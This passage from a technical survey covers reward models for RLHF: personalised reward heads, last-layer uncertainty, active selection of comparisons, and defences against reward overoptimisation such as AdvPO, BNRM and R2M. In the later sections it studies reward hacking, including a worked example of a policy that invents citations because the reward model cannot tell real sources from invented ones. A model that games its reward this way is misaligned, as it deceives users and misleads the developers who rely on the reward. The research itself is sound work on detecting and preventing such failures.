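V_within is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss. More comparisons per rater reduce only the V_within term, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero.

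Take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 20,000 labels.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.148 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.027 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.004 |

Asking as many people as possible gives the best estimate of the population's loss. Personalised training, however, needs more than one label per rater, because a single comparison provides very little information about that rater's head.

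The bound for a trained model has an extra term, the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class. In the general case, Barreto and colleagues limit this logarithm only to something proportional to the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, so the bound is useful only for showing how m and n matter.

The experiments also don't follow the training procedure that the bound assumes. For the bound to cover new users, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of θ_h as part of the model, which means that training would also have to fit each rater's head to a small separate sample. In their experiments, they instead train the raters' heads jointly with φ.

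### How well the new heads predict

The experiments use artificial raters, whose level of disagreement can be controlled. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its proportion of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater likes or dislikes each property and always prefers the response with the higher total. By default, there are 60 raters, and each one likes each property with probability 0.7. The model is never given the 13 properties.

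The researchers trained on UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then fitted heads for 500 new users and tested them on new comparisons. The ranges are 99% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Labels from the new user | Accuracy of RFM, % |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 ± 2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5 ± 1.1 |
| 5 | 58.9 ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5 ± 1.8 |
| 30 | 76.6 ± 7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7 ± 3.3 |
| 90 | 79.0 ± 1.7 |

A single reward model for everyone reaches 62.6%, so a user who has labelled five comparisons or fewer is better off with the shared model, while ten are enough for a clear gain. Identifying one of these users exactly would take about 11.5 bits, and each comparison provides at most one, so ten labels are too few for a perfect head.

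The shared model probably does nearly as well as any shared model can here. If the properties were independent and equally variable, the average rater's reward would correlate at about 0.4 with a typical user's reward. Two Gaussian quantities with correlation ρ agree in sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 63% for ρ = 0.4.

Barreto and colleagues also compared RFM with other ways to personalise, each given ten labels per user.

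| Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| New head on the shared model's 1,024 features | 62.9 ± 1.8 |
| Frozen language model, small network with three hidden layers | 55.4 ± 3.8 |
| Frozen language model, small network with five hidden layers | 52.4 ± 2.7 |
| RFM, 32 features | 70.5 ± 1.8 |

The small networks train together with the users' heads, so they have far more to learn from ten labels. Even with 100 labels, they reach only about 57%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten of the user's choices in the prompt. Both models date from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

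Barreto and colleagues conclude from the first row that features learned without distinguishing raters can't capture how people differ. This is plausible, since predicting the average only requires one direction in feature space. But the test is inconclusive because the new heads were not fitted exactly. Gradient descent started from the shared model's head and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with about 384 examples' worth of updates per user. The heads may have stayed near their starting point, which would also explain why the accuracy hardly changed.

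An exact fit would take a fraction of a second, but it needs a penalty because, with 32 features, some head can almost always get all ten comparisons right. Penalising the distance from the average rater's head would give a unique answer. It would also keep the head close to the shared model for users with only one or two labels, for whom RFM currently does worse.

Barreto and colleagues also tested the reward models on choosing responses. They generated 40 responses to each test prompt with two larger Gemma models and took the one each reward model scored highest. With 30 labels per user, the user liked RFM's choice more often than the shared model's, and the gap widened as the number of candidates grew.

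Results with more realistic preferences were less clear. The researchers used eight public reward models as raters on UltraFeedback and ten on another data set, PersonalLLM, and held out each one in turn as the new user. They removed comparisons on which at most two raters disagreed with the majority. With 50 labels, RFM matched or beat the shared model in most cases. Because these raters were trained on pooled human judgements, Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with individual people, but they did not test this.

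### What the first stage has to provide

In both designs, the frozen features must contain everything the new head needs. Higuchi and colleagues prove that theirs do, because once u is found, the rest of the problem is a function of one variable. RFM has no such proof, and whether its features suffice depends on the raters as well as the training.

The raters' tastes have to vary in enough directions for the learned features to fit new users. Suppose responses differ in humour and detail, and every rater who likes one dislikes the other to the same extent. One feature, humour minus detail, then predicts all of their choices. A new user who likes both has a reward of humour plus detail, which this feature cannot express, and adding more raters of the same kind would not help. In the artificial experiments, 60 raters with independent tastes almost certainly cover all 13 directions.

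In RFM, the new user's choices are independent of φ because they played no part in training it. But the prompts and responses used to fit the head come from the data that trained φ, and a large network may represent these differently from unfamiliar ones.

### When a user cares about something the features omit

If φ omits a property that matters to a user, a misspecification error remains no matter how many comparisons the user labels. The sign formula roughly estimates this error, assuming the omitted property is independent of the features and accounts for a given share of the variance in the user's reward.

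| Share of variance omitted | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/13 | 91% |
| 1/4 | 83% |
| 1/2 | 75% |
| All | 50% |

The experiments of Barreto and colleagues do not test this case, because all new users judge responses by the same 13 properties as the raters. One experiment drew raters and users from different distributions, but these differed only in how common each taste was. This difference lowered the accuracy of RFM, and lowered that of the shared model much more.

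In the Gaussian model, an omitted direction would do limited harm. If the reward also contained a separate term that depended on a direction at right angles to u, the two terms would be independent, so the omitted term would act as extra noise and the fit of g would stay correct on average. The policy would miss the chance to improve the omitted term but would not make it worse.

Properties of text are rarely independent, so the head can make a more damaging error by rewarding a property that is only correlated with what the user wants. Suppose a user wants answers that cite sources, and φ measures length but not citations. Answers with sources tend to be longer, so logistic regression gives length a positive weight and predicts this user's choices fairly well. A policy trained on that reward can produce long answers without sources.

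A developer may notice the problem if accuracy on a user's held-out comparisons levels off well below that of other users. Adding the user to the raters and retraining φ could fix it, but retraining changes the coordinates for everyone, so every stored head would need to be refitted. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer can also add hand-made features, such as a measure of factuality. This doesn't change the existing coordinates, so other users' heads remain valid with a weight of zero on the new feature.

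## Last-layer uncertainty in choosing comparisons and optimising policies

The developer of a reward model has to decide which comparisons to collect next and how far to trust the rewards while training a policy on them. If φ is fixed, both decisions depend on the uncertainty in θ, which takes little computation. Methods that apply this idea to large networks mostly use formulas derived for frozen features without meeting the assumptions behind them.

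### Sampling many heads cheaply

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced Bayesian REX, which learns the reward of an Atari game from 12 ranked recordings of play. A network first learns 64 features of the game's state, partly from the rankings and partly from tasks that need no labels, such as predicting which action the player took between two frames. The researchers then freeze the network. Because the reward is linear in the features, the total reward of a recording is

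Σ_s θ · φ(s) = θ · Σ_s φ(s).

The network processes each recording once, and the learner stores only the sum of that recording's features. Testing another head then takes 12 inner products instead of a pass through the network for every frame. In about five minutes on a laptop, Bayesian REX could therefore draw 100,000 heads from the posterior distribution, which favours heads that explain the 66 pairwise rankings. An older Bayesian method needed more than ten hours on a GPU to draw one sample, because it had to train a policy for every candidate reward.

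Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best recording in all five games. In Breakout, the policy scored 391 on average, while the best recording scored 32.

The sampled heads also give a lower bound on how good a policy is. Brown and colleagues sum the features along the policy's games, compute the total reward under every sampled head, and take the 5th percentile as the bound. Although the bound was misleading in Breakout, in Beam Rider it exposed a policy that does nothing and so survives until the emulator stops. That policy's average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, but its lower bound was −1,557.

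| Breakout policy | True score | Mean prediction | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained policy | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Policy trained on the most probable head | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The differences between 12 feature sums span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions, so the rankings leave at least 53 directions untested. The strong policy reached parts of the game that were in none of the recordings, where the heads predicted different rewards. The idle policy never releases the ball, so it stays on a screen that presumably appears in every recording, where most of the heads predicted a small positive reward. Adding one game from each policy to the rankings corrected both bounds.

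### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

An active learner would request such informative labels from the start. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) choose comparisons by applying a criterion from classical experimental design to the last layer of a reward model.

Let v be the feature difference of a pair, p = σ(θ · v) the probability that the first response wins, and y the outcome (1 or 0). The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is (y − p)v. The Fisher information is the expected outer product of this derivative with itself, and the variance of y is p(1 − p), so

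I = E[(y − p)²] · v vᵀ = p(1 − p) · v vᵀ.

A pair is therefore informative if its features differ a lot and its outcome is hard to predict. These conditions conflict when the difference lies along θ, because a larger difference then makes the outcome more predictable. The table shows this for a single feature with θ = 1.

| Feature difference | Probability that the better response wins | Information |
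|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.09 |

In the table, the pair with p closest to ½ is the least informative, and the most informative pair has a clear favourite. With more features, a pair can have a large difference and still have p = ½. If θ = (1, 0), a difference of (0, 3) gives p = ½ and an information of 2.25 about the second weight, while (3, 0) gives only 0.41 about the first. But a learner that requested only pairs with p = ½ would learn nothing about the length of θ.

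To choose a batch, Shen and colleagues sum the information matrices of its pairs and look for the batch whose sum has the largest determinant, a criterion called D-optimality. A larger determinant means a confidence ellipsoid of smaller volume. Adding one pair to an information matrix I multiplies its determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) · ‖v‖²_{I⁻¹}. For a single pair, D-optimality is therefore the maximum-width rule with an extra factor, p(1 − p), for the uncertainty of the outcome.

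Searching all possible batches from 20,000 candidate pairs would take far too long. Shen and colleagues instead score each pair by p(1 − p) · vᵀS⁻¹v, where S is the total information of the candidates, and either pick the pairs with the highest scores or sample pairs in proportion to their scores. Near-identical pairs get nearly the same score, so a batch can fill up with them even though each adds less information than the last.

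### Whether the criterion suffers from drift

In these experiments, the language model only supplies fixed embeddings. The reward model is a small network on top of them, with three hidden layers of 64 units, and φ is the output of its last hidden layer. Shen and colleagues retrain the whole reward network after every batch of labels, so φ changes between rounds.

The basic version of the criterion computes the information of new candidates with the current network and ignores earlier labels, so it can't use outdated statistics. A second version adds the information from past comparisons. If the learner also computes this with the current features, it avoids the kind of mistake in the example where retraining swapped the features of two inputs. Recomputing the features requires little work here, since the stored embeddings only have to go through a small network.

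Drift can still waste labels, because a comparison that was informative about the old features may give little information about the new ones. But it doesn't invalidate any guarantee, because Shen and colleagues don't claim one for the retrained network, and they train the head by gradient descent together with the other layers instead of fitting it exactly.

### How well the selection worked

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. Existing reward models supplied the preference labels in place of human annotators. In each round, the learner was given responses to 500 prompts and requested between 125 and 1,000 comparisons. The baselines included choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted reward differences, choosing those with the largest, maximising the determinant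 without the factor p(1 − p), and BatchBALD, which selects the pairs whose outcomes would reveal most about the weights of a Bayesian neural network.

In learning curves over five random seeds, both versions of D-optimality ranked responses to held-out prompts more accurately than the other methods and varied less. They also did better at picking the best of 500 responses. The results held for all three language models and both data sets.

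Picking the pair with the largest predicted difference did worse. Li and colleagues' active-learning program used nearly this rule, which may be one reason active choice helped so little.

Smaller batches worked better for D-optimality. This could be because the features are more up to date when the learner chooses each pair, or because a small batch can hold fewer near-identical pairs.

All methods also improved when the learner could compare responses to different prompts, and the rule that picks closely matched responses improved most. Fisher information may explain this. When two responses are equally good, comparing them gives more information the more their features differ, and features often differ little between responses to the same prompt but can differ greatly across prompts. The gain may be smaller with human annotators, because a reward model can score any two responses on a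 common scale, but people may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

### AdvPO: training a policy against the worst plausible head

Uncertainty in θ can also limit how far a policy exploits errors in the reward model. In reward overoptimisation, the predicted reward keeps rising during policy training while the true reward falls. A common defence trains several reward models and penalises responses on which they disagree, which takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the confidence width of the last layer instead. Their method, AdvPO, chooses the policy π that maximises

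min over ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ b of θ · g(π), minus τ · KL.

Here g(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as the ones annotators preferred. The last term is the usual KL penalty, M plays the role of the Gram matrix, and b is the radius of the confidence set. The inner minimum has a formula:

θ̂ · g(π) − b · ‖g(π)‖_{M⁻¹}.

This is the pessimistic score of Zhu and colleagues, with the average reference response as the reference vector. The minimising head is θ̂ − (b/‖g‖_{M⁻¹}) · M⁻¹g. AdvPO scores responses with this head during training, which reduces the reward for moving away from the reference responses in directions with little data.

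Penalising the average is less pessimistic than penalising each response. Suppose half of a policy's responses differ from the reference by (0, 1) and half by (0, −1), and each difference has a width of 1. A penalty on each response lowers the average score by b, but the average difference g is zero, so AdvPO subtracts nothing. This is correct for the average score, because any error in the head cancels between the two halves.

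### Gaps in the justification

Zhang and colleagues derive their error bound by following Xu and colleagues' analysis of Neural-LinUCB, so they assume an infinitely wide network. The bound also contains a constant for the part of the reward that the last-layer features miss, which they drop because it is the same for all responses. But the constant is only an upper limit on this error, and the error itself can differ between responses.

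A more concrete problem is that their matrix M sums the outer products of individual feature vectors instead of feature differences. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons between responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the first feature measures politeness. Both responses are always polite, so the data can't show whether politeness matters. With λ = 1, the width of (1, 0) is 1 under the Gram matrix of differences but only 0.1 under M. AdvPO would therefore underestimate the risk of a policy that becomes rude.

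The proof fails in the same example because it requires the logistic loss to have a curvature of at least some positive multiple of M in every direction, and the curvature along (1, 0) is zero. Using feature differences would repair this step.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues tune b. They tried four values of b² between 1 and 15 and chose one that kept the uncertainty stable late in policy training and gave a high predicted reward on validation prompts. AdvPO is best understood as a heuristic penalty whose form comes from the theory.

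### What AdvPO achieved

Zhang and colleagues first used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained a 7-billion-parameter one on its choices, with 30% of the pairs randomly mislabelled. They removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimisation. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the true reward rose and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising. AdvPO kept the true reward high. The confidence width generally grew with the difference between predicted and true reward, more reliably than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did.

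They then trained reward models on real human preferences from two data sets, Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' responses in both orders, and three people voted when the two results conflicted or there was a tie. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost.

| Opponent | Dialogues: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
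|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| PPO, width penalty on each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| PPO, penalty from three reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

PPO with reference responses is the most useful comparison for judging the uncertainty term, because it differs from AdvPO mainly in lacking that term. On summaries, AdvPO leads it by 16 points and ordinary PPO by 57. If AdvPO and PPO with reference responses were equally good, differences at least as large as those observed between them would occur about 7% of the time with the 200 dialogue prompts and 12% of the time with the 100 posts. The results favour AdvPO on both data sets, but they are not strong evidence for the uncertainty term.

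The choice of checkpoint may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest predicted reward on validation prompts, which is a poor criterion if the predicted reward has become unreliable. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. One could apply the same rule to PPO without changing how it trains.

### The blind spot of last-layer uncertainty

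Even a correct confidence width measures only the uncertainty about θ for a given φ. If the network maps an unfamiliar response close to familiar ones, the width is small however unusual the response is. Sampling 100,000 heads doesn't fix this, because each head assigns equal rewards to two responses with the same features.

Suppose one feature is 1 for answers that cite sources and 0 for plain answers, and no feature distinguishes real sources from invented ones. The true reward is 2 for an answer with real sources, −2 for one with invented sources, and 0 for a plain answer. In the training data, 95% of the answers with sources cite real ones. After 10,000 comparisons with plain answers, logistic regression estimates the feature's reward at about 1.7, with a width of 0.01.

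A policy trained on this reward will cite sources more often, and inventing them may be easier than finding real ones. If 80% of its sources are invented, its answers that cite sources have an average true reward of −1.2. Their predicted reward is still 1.7 and the width is still 0.01, so even a pessimistic method does not discourage such answers.

Policy optimisation tends to find such responses because it favours any response with a high-scoring feature vector, including kinds of response that were rare in the training data. A width penalty steers the policy away from unfamiliar feature vectors, but it is the same for a familiar response and an unfamiliar one with the same features. Fine-tuning φ on preferences may make such overlaps more common, because training gives the network no incentive to separate responses whose differences didn't matter for predicting the labels.

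New labels alone don't solve the problem either. If annotators compare the new policy's answers with plain ones and the learner refits the head to these comparisons, the reward for the feature falls to about −1, so the reward model penalises real sources too. The developer has to change φ because the existing features can't express the correction, as they could in Breakout, where two new rankings were enough.

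It is unclear how large the blind spot is in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated test, the width grew with the error, so much of that error must have been visible in the last layer. But both reward models came from the LLaMA family and may have failed to distinguish many of the same responses. The test can't detect an error that the larger model shares. Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to the last layer as a limitation and suggest adding intermediate layers, which may retain distinctions that the last layer has lost.

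### Measuring uncertainty beyond the head

Later methods try to capture more than the uncertainty about θ. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), the network predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and policy training subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The paper reports less reward hacking and more stable training over long runs. But the network computes the distribution from its representation of the response, so it can still miss differences between responses that the representation leaves out.

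*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains the penalty separately from the reward and applies it to best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. The penalty should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. A separate penalty could in principle detect unfamiliar responses that the reward model treats as familiar. It also has to work on new kinds of prompts, so the paper trains it on grade-school maths problems and tests it on harder maths and a broad set of reasoning tasks.

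Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, treat both the features and the head as random. Their model, BNRM, requires all features and weights to be non-negative and pushes most of them towards zero, so that each reward depends on a few factors. The language model is trained jointly with the rest of the model. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training comparisons, BNRM raised accuracy from 70.3% to 83.6% on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1% to 75.2% on MT-Bench, two data sets outside the training distribution. On a test in which the worse responses are deliberately longer, it reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12.

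BNRM still has the blind spot, because it computes the feature distribution from the language model's last hidden vector. Two responses with the same hidden vector get the same distribution. The better accuracy suggests that training with these constraints improves the representation, which is a different benefit from detecting when the representation is wrong.

The evidence that BNRM leads to better policies is weaker than the paper suggests. Duan and colleagues trained two language models against it and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks. But the printed averages for the original models don't match their scores on the individual benchmarks, and recomputing them reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first model's remaining gain comes from two benchmarks, and its average gain on the other six is only 0.6 points. For the second model, four of the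 five rival reward models produce a higher recomputed average than BNRM.

### Reward models that adapt during policy training

A reward model can also change as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model's language model frozen but give its head the policy's hidden states as a second input. Their method, R2M, repeats the following steps during policy training.

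1. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and R2M stores its last-layer hidden states for them.
2. An attention module extracts a vector from these states. R2M averages it with the reward model's own feature vector, giving the new vector more weight as training goes on, and the head turns the result into a reward.
3. The policy trains on the rewards.
4. R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a winner and a loser. It then updates the attention module and the head with the Bradley-Terry loss and a term that spreads the rewards further apart.

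The features therefore change in every round, although the large network stays frozen. Huang and colleagues compared R2M with a fixed reward model and with one that updates only its head on the same kind of self-generated labels. The table gives win rates in percent for policies trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The dialogue figures are adjusted for length.

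| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Reddit summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Head updated | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating only the head helped a little on dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries by more than 8 points. The update is unreliable because it uses no human judgements. Let v be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. The head already scores the winner higher, so θ · v is positive, and a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss adds a positive multiple of v to θ, which makes the head more confident in its existing ranking of that pair. Adding such pairs to a Gram matrix would also shrink the confidence widths without new evidence about what people prefer.

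R2M's larger gains seem to depend on the policy's hidden states. When Huang and colleagues replaced these states with random noise of the same mean and variance, the Llama win rate fell from 34.5 to 25.4, below the fixed reward model's result. The policy's network provides a second feature map, which may distinguish responses that the reward model maps to the same point. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, R2M's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 78.6% during Llama's training, compared with 72.3% for the fixed reward model. This improvement is surprisingly large for a model that labels its own training pairs, and needs independent replication.

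The new features can reduce the blind spot only if the labels reflect the right distinctions. In the example with sources, the policy's hidden states might well reveal which sources are invented. But the reward model gives a high score to any answer that cites sources, so R2M could label an answer with invented sources as the winner and train the reward model to score it higher based on the new features.
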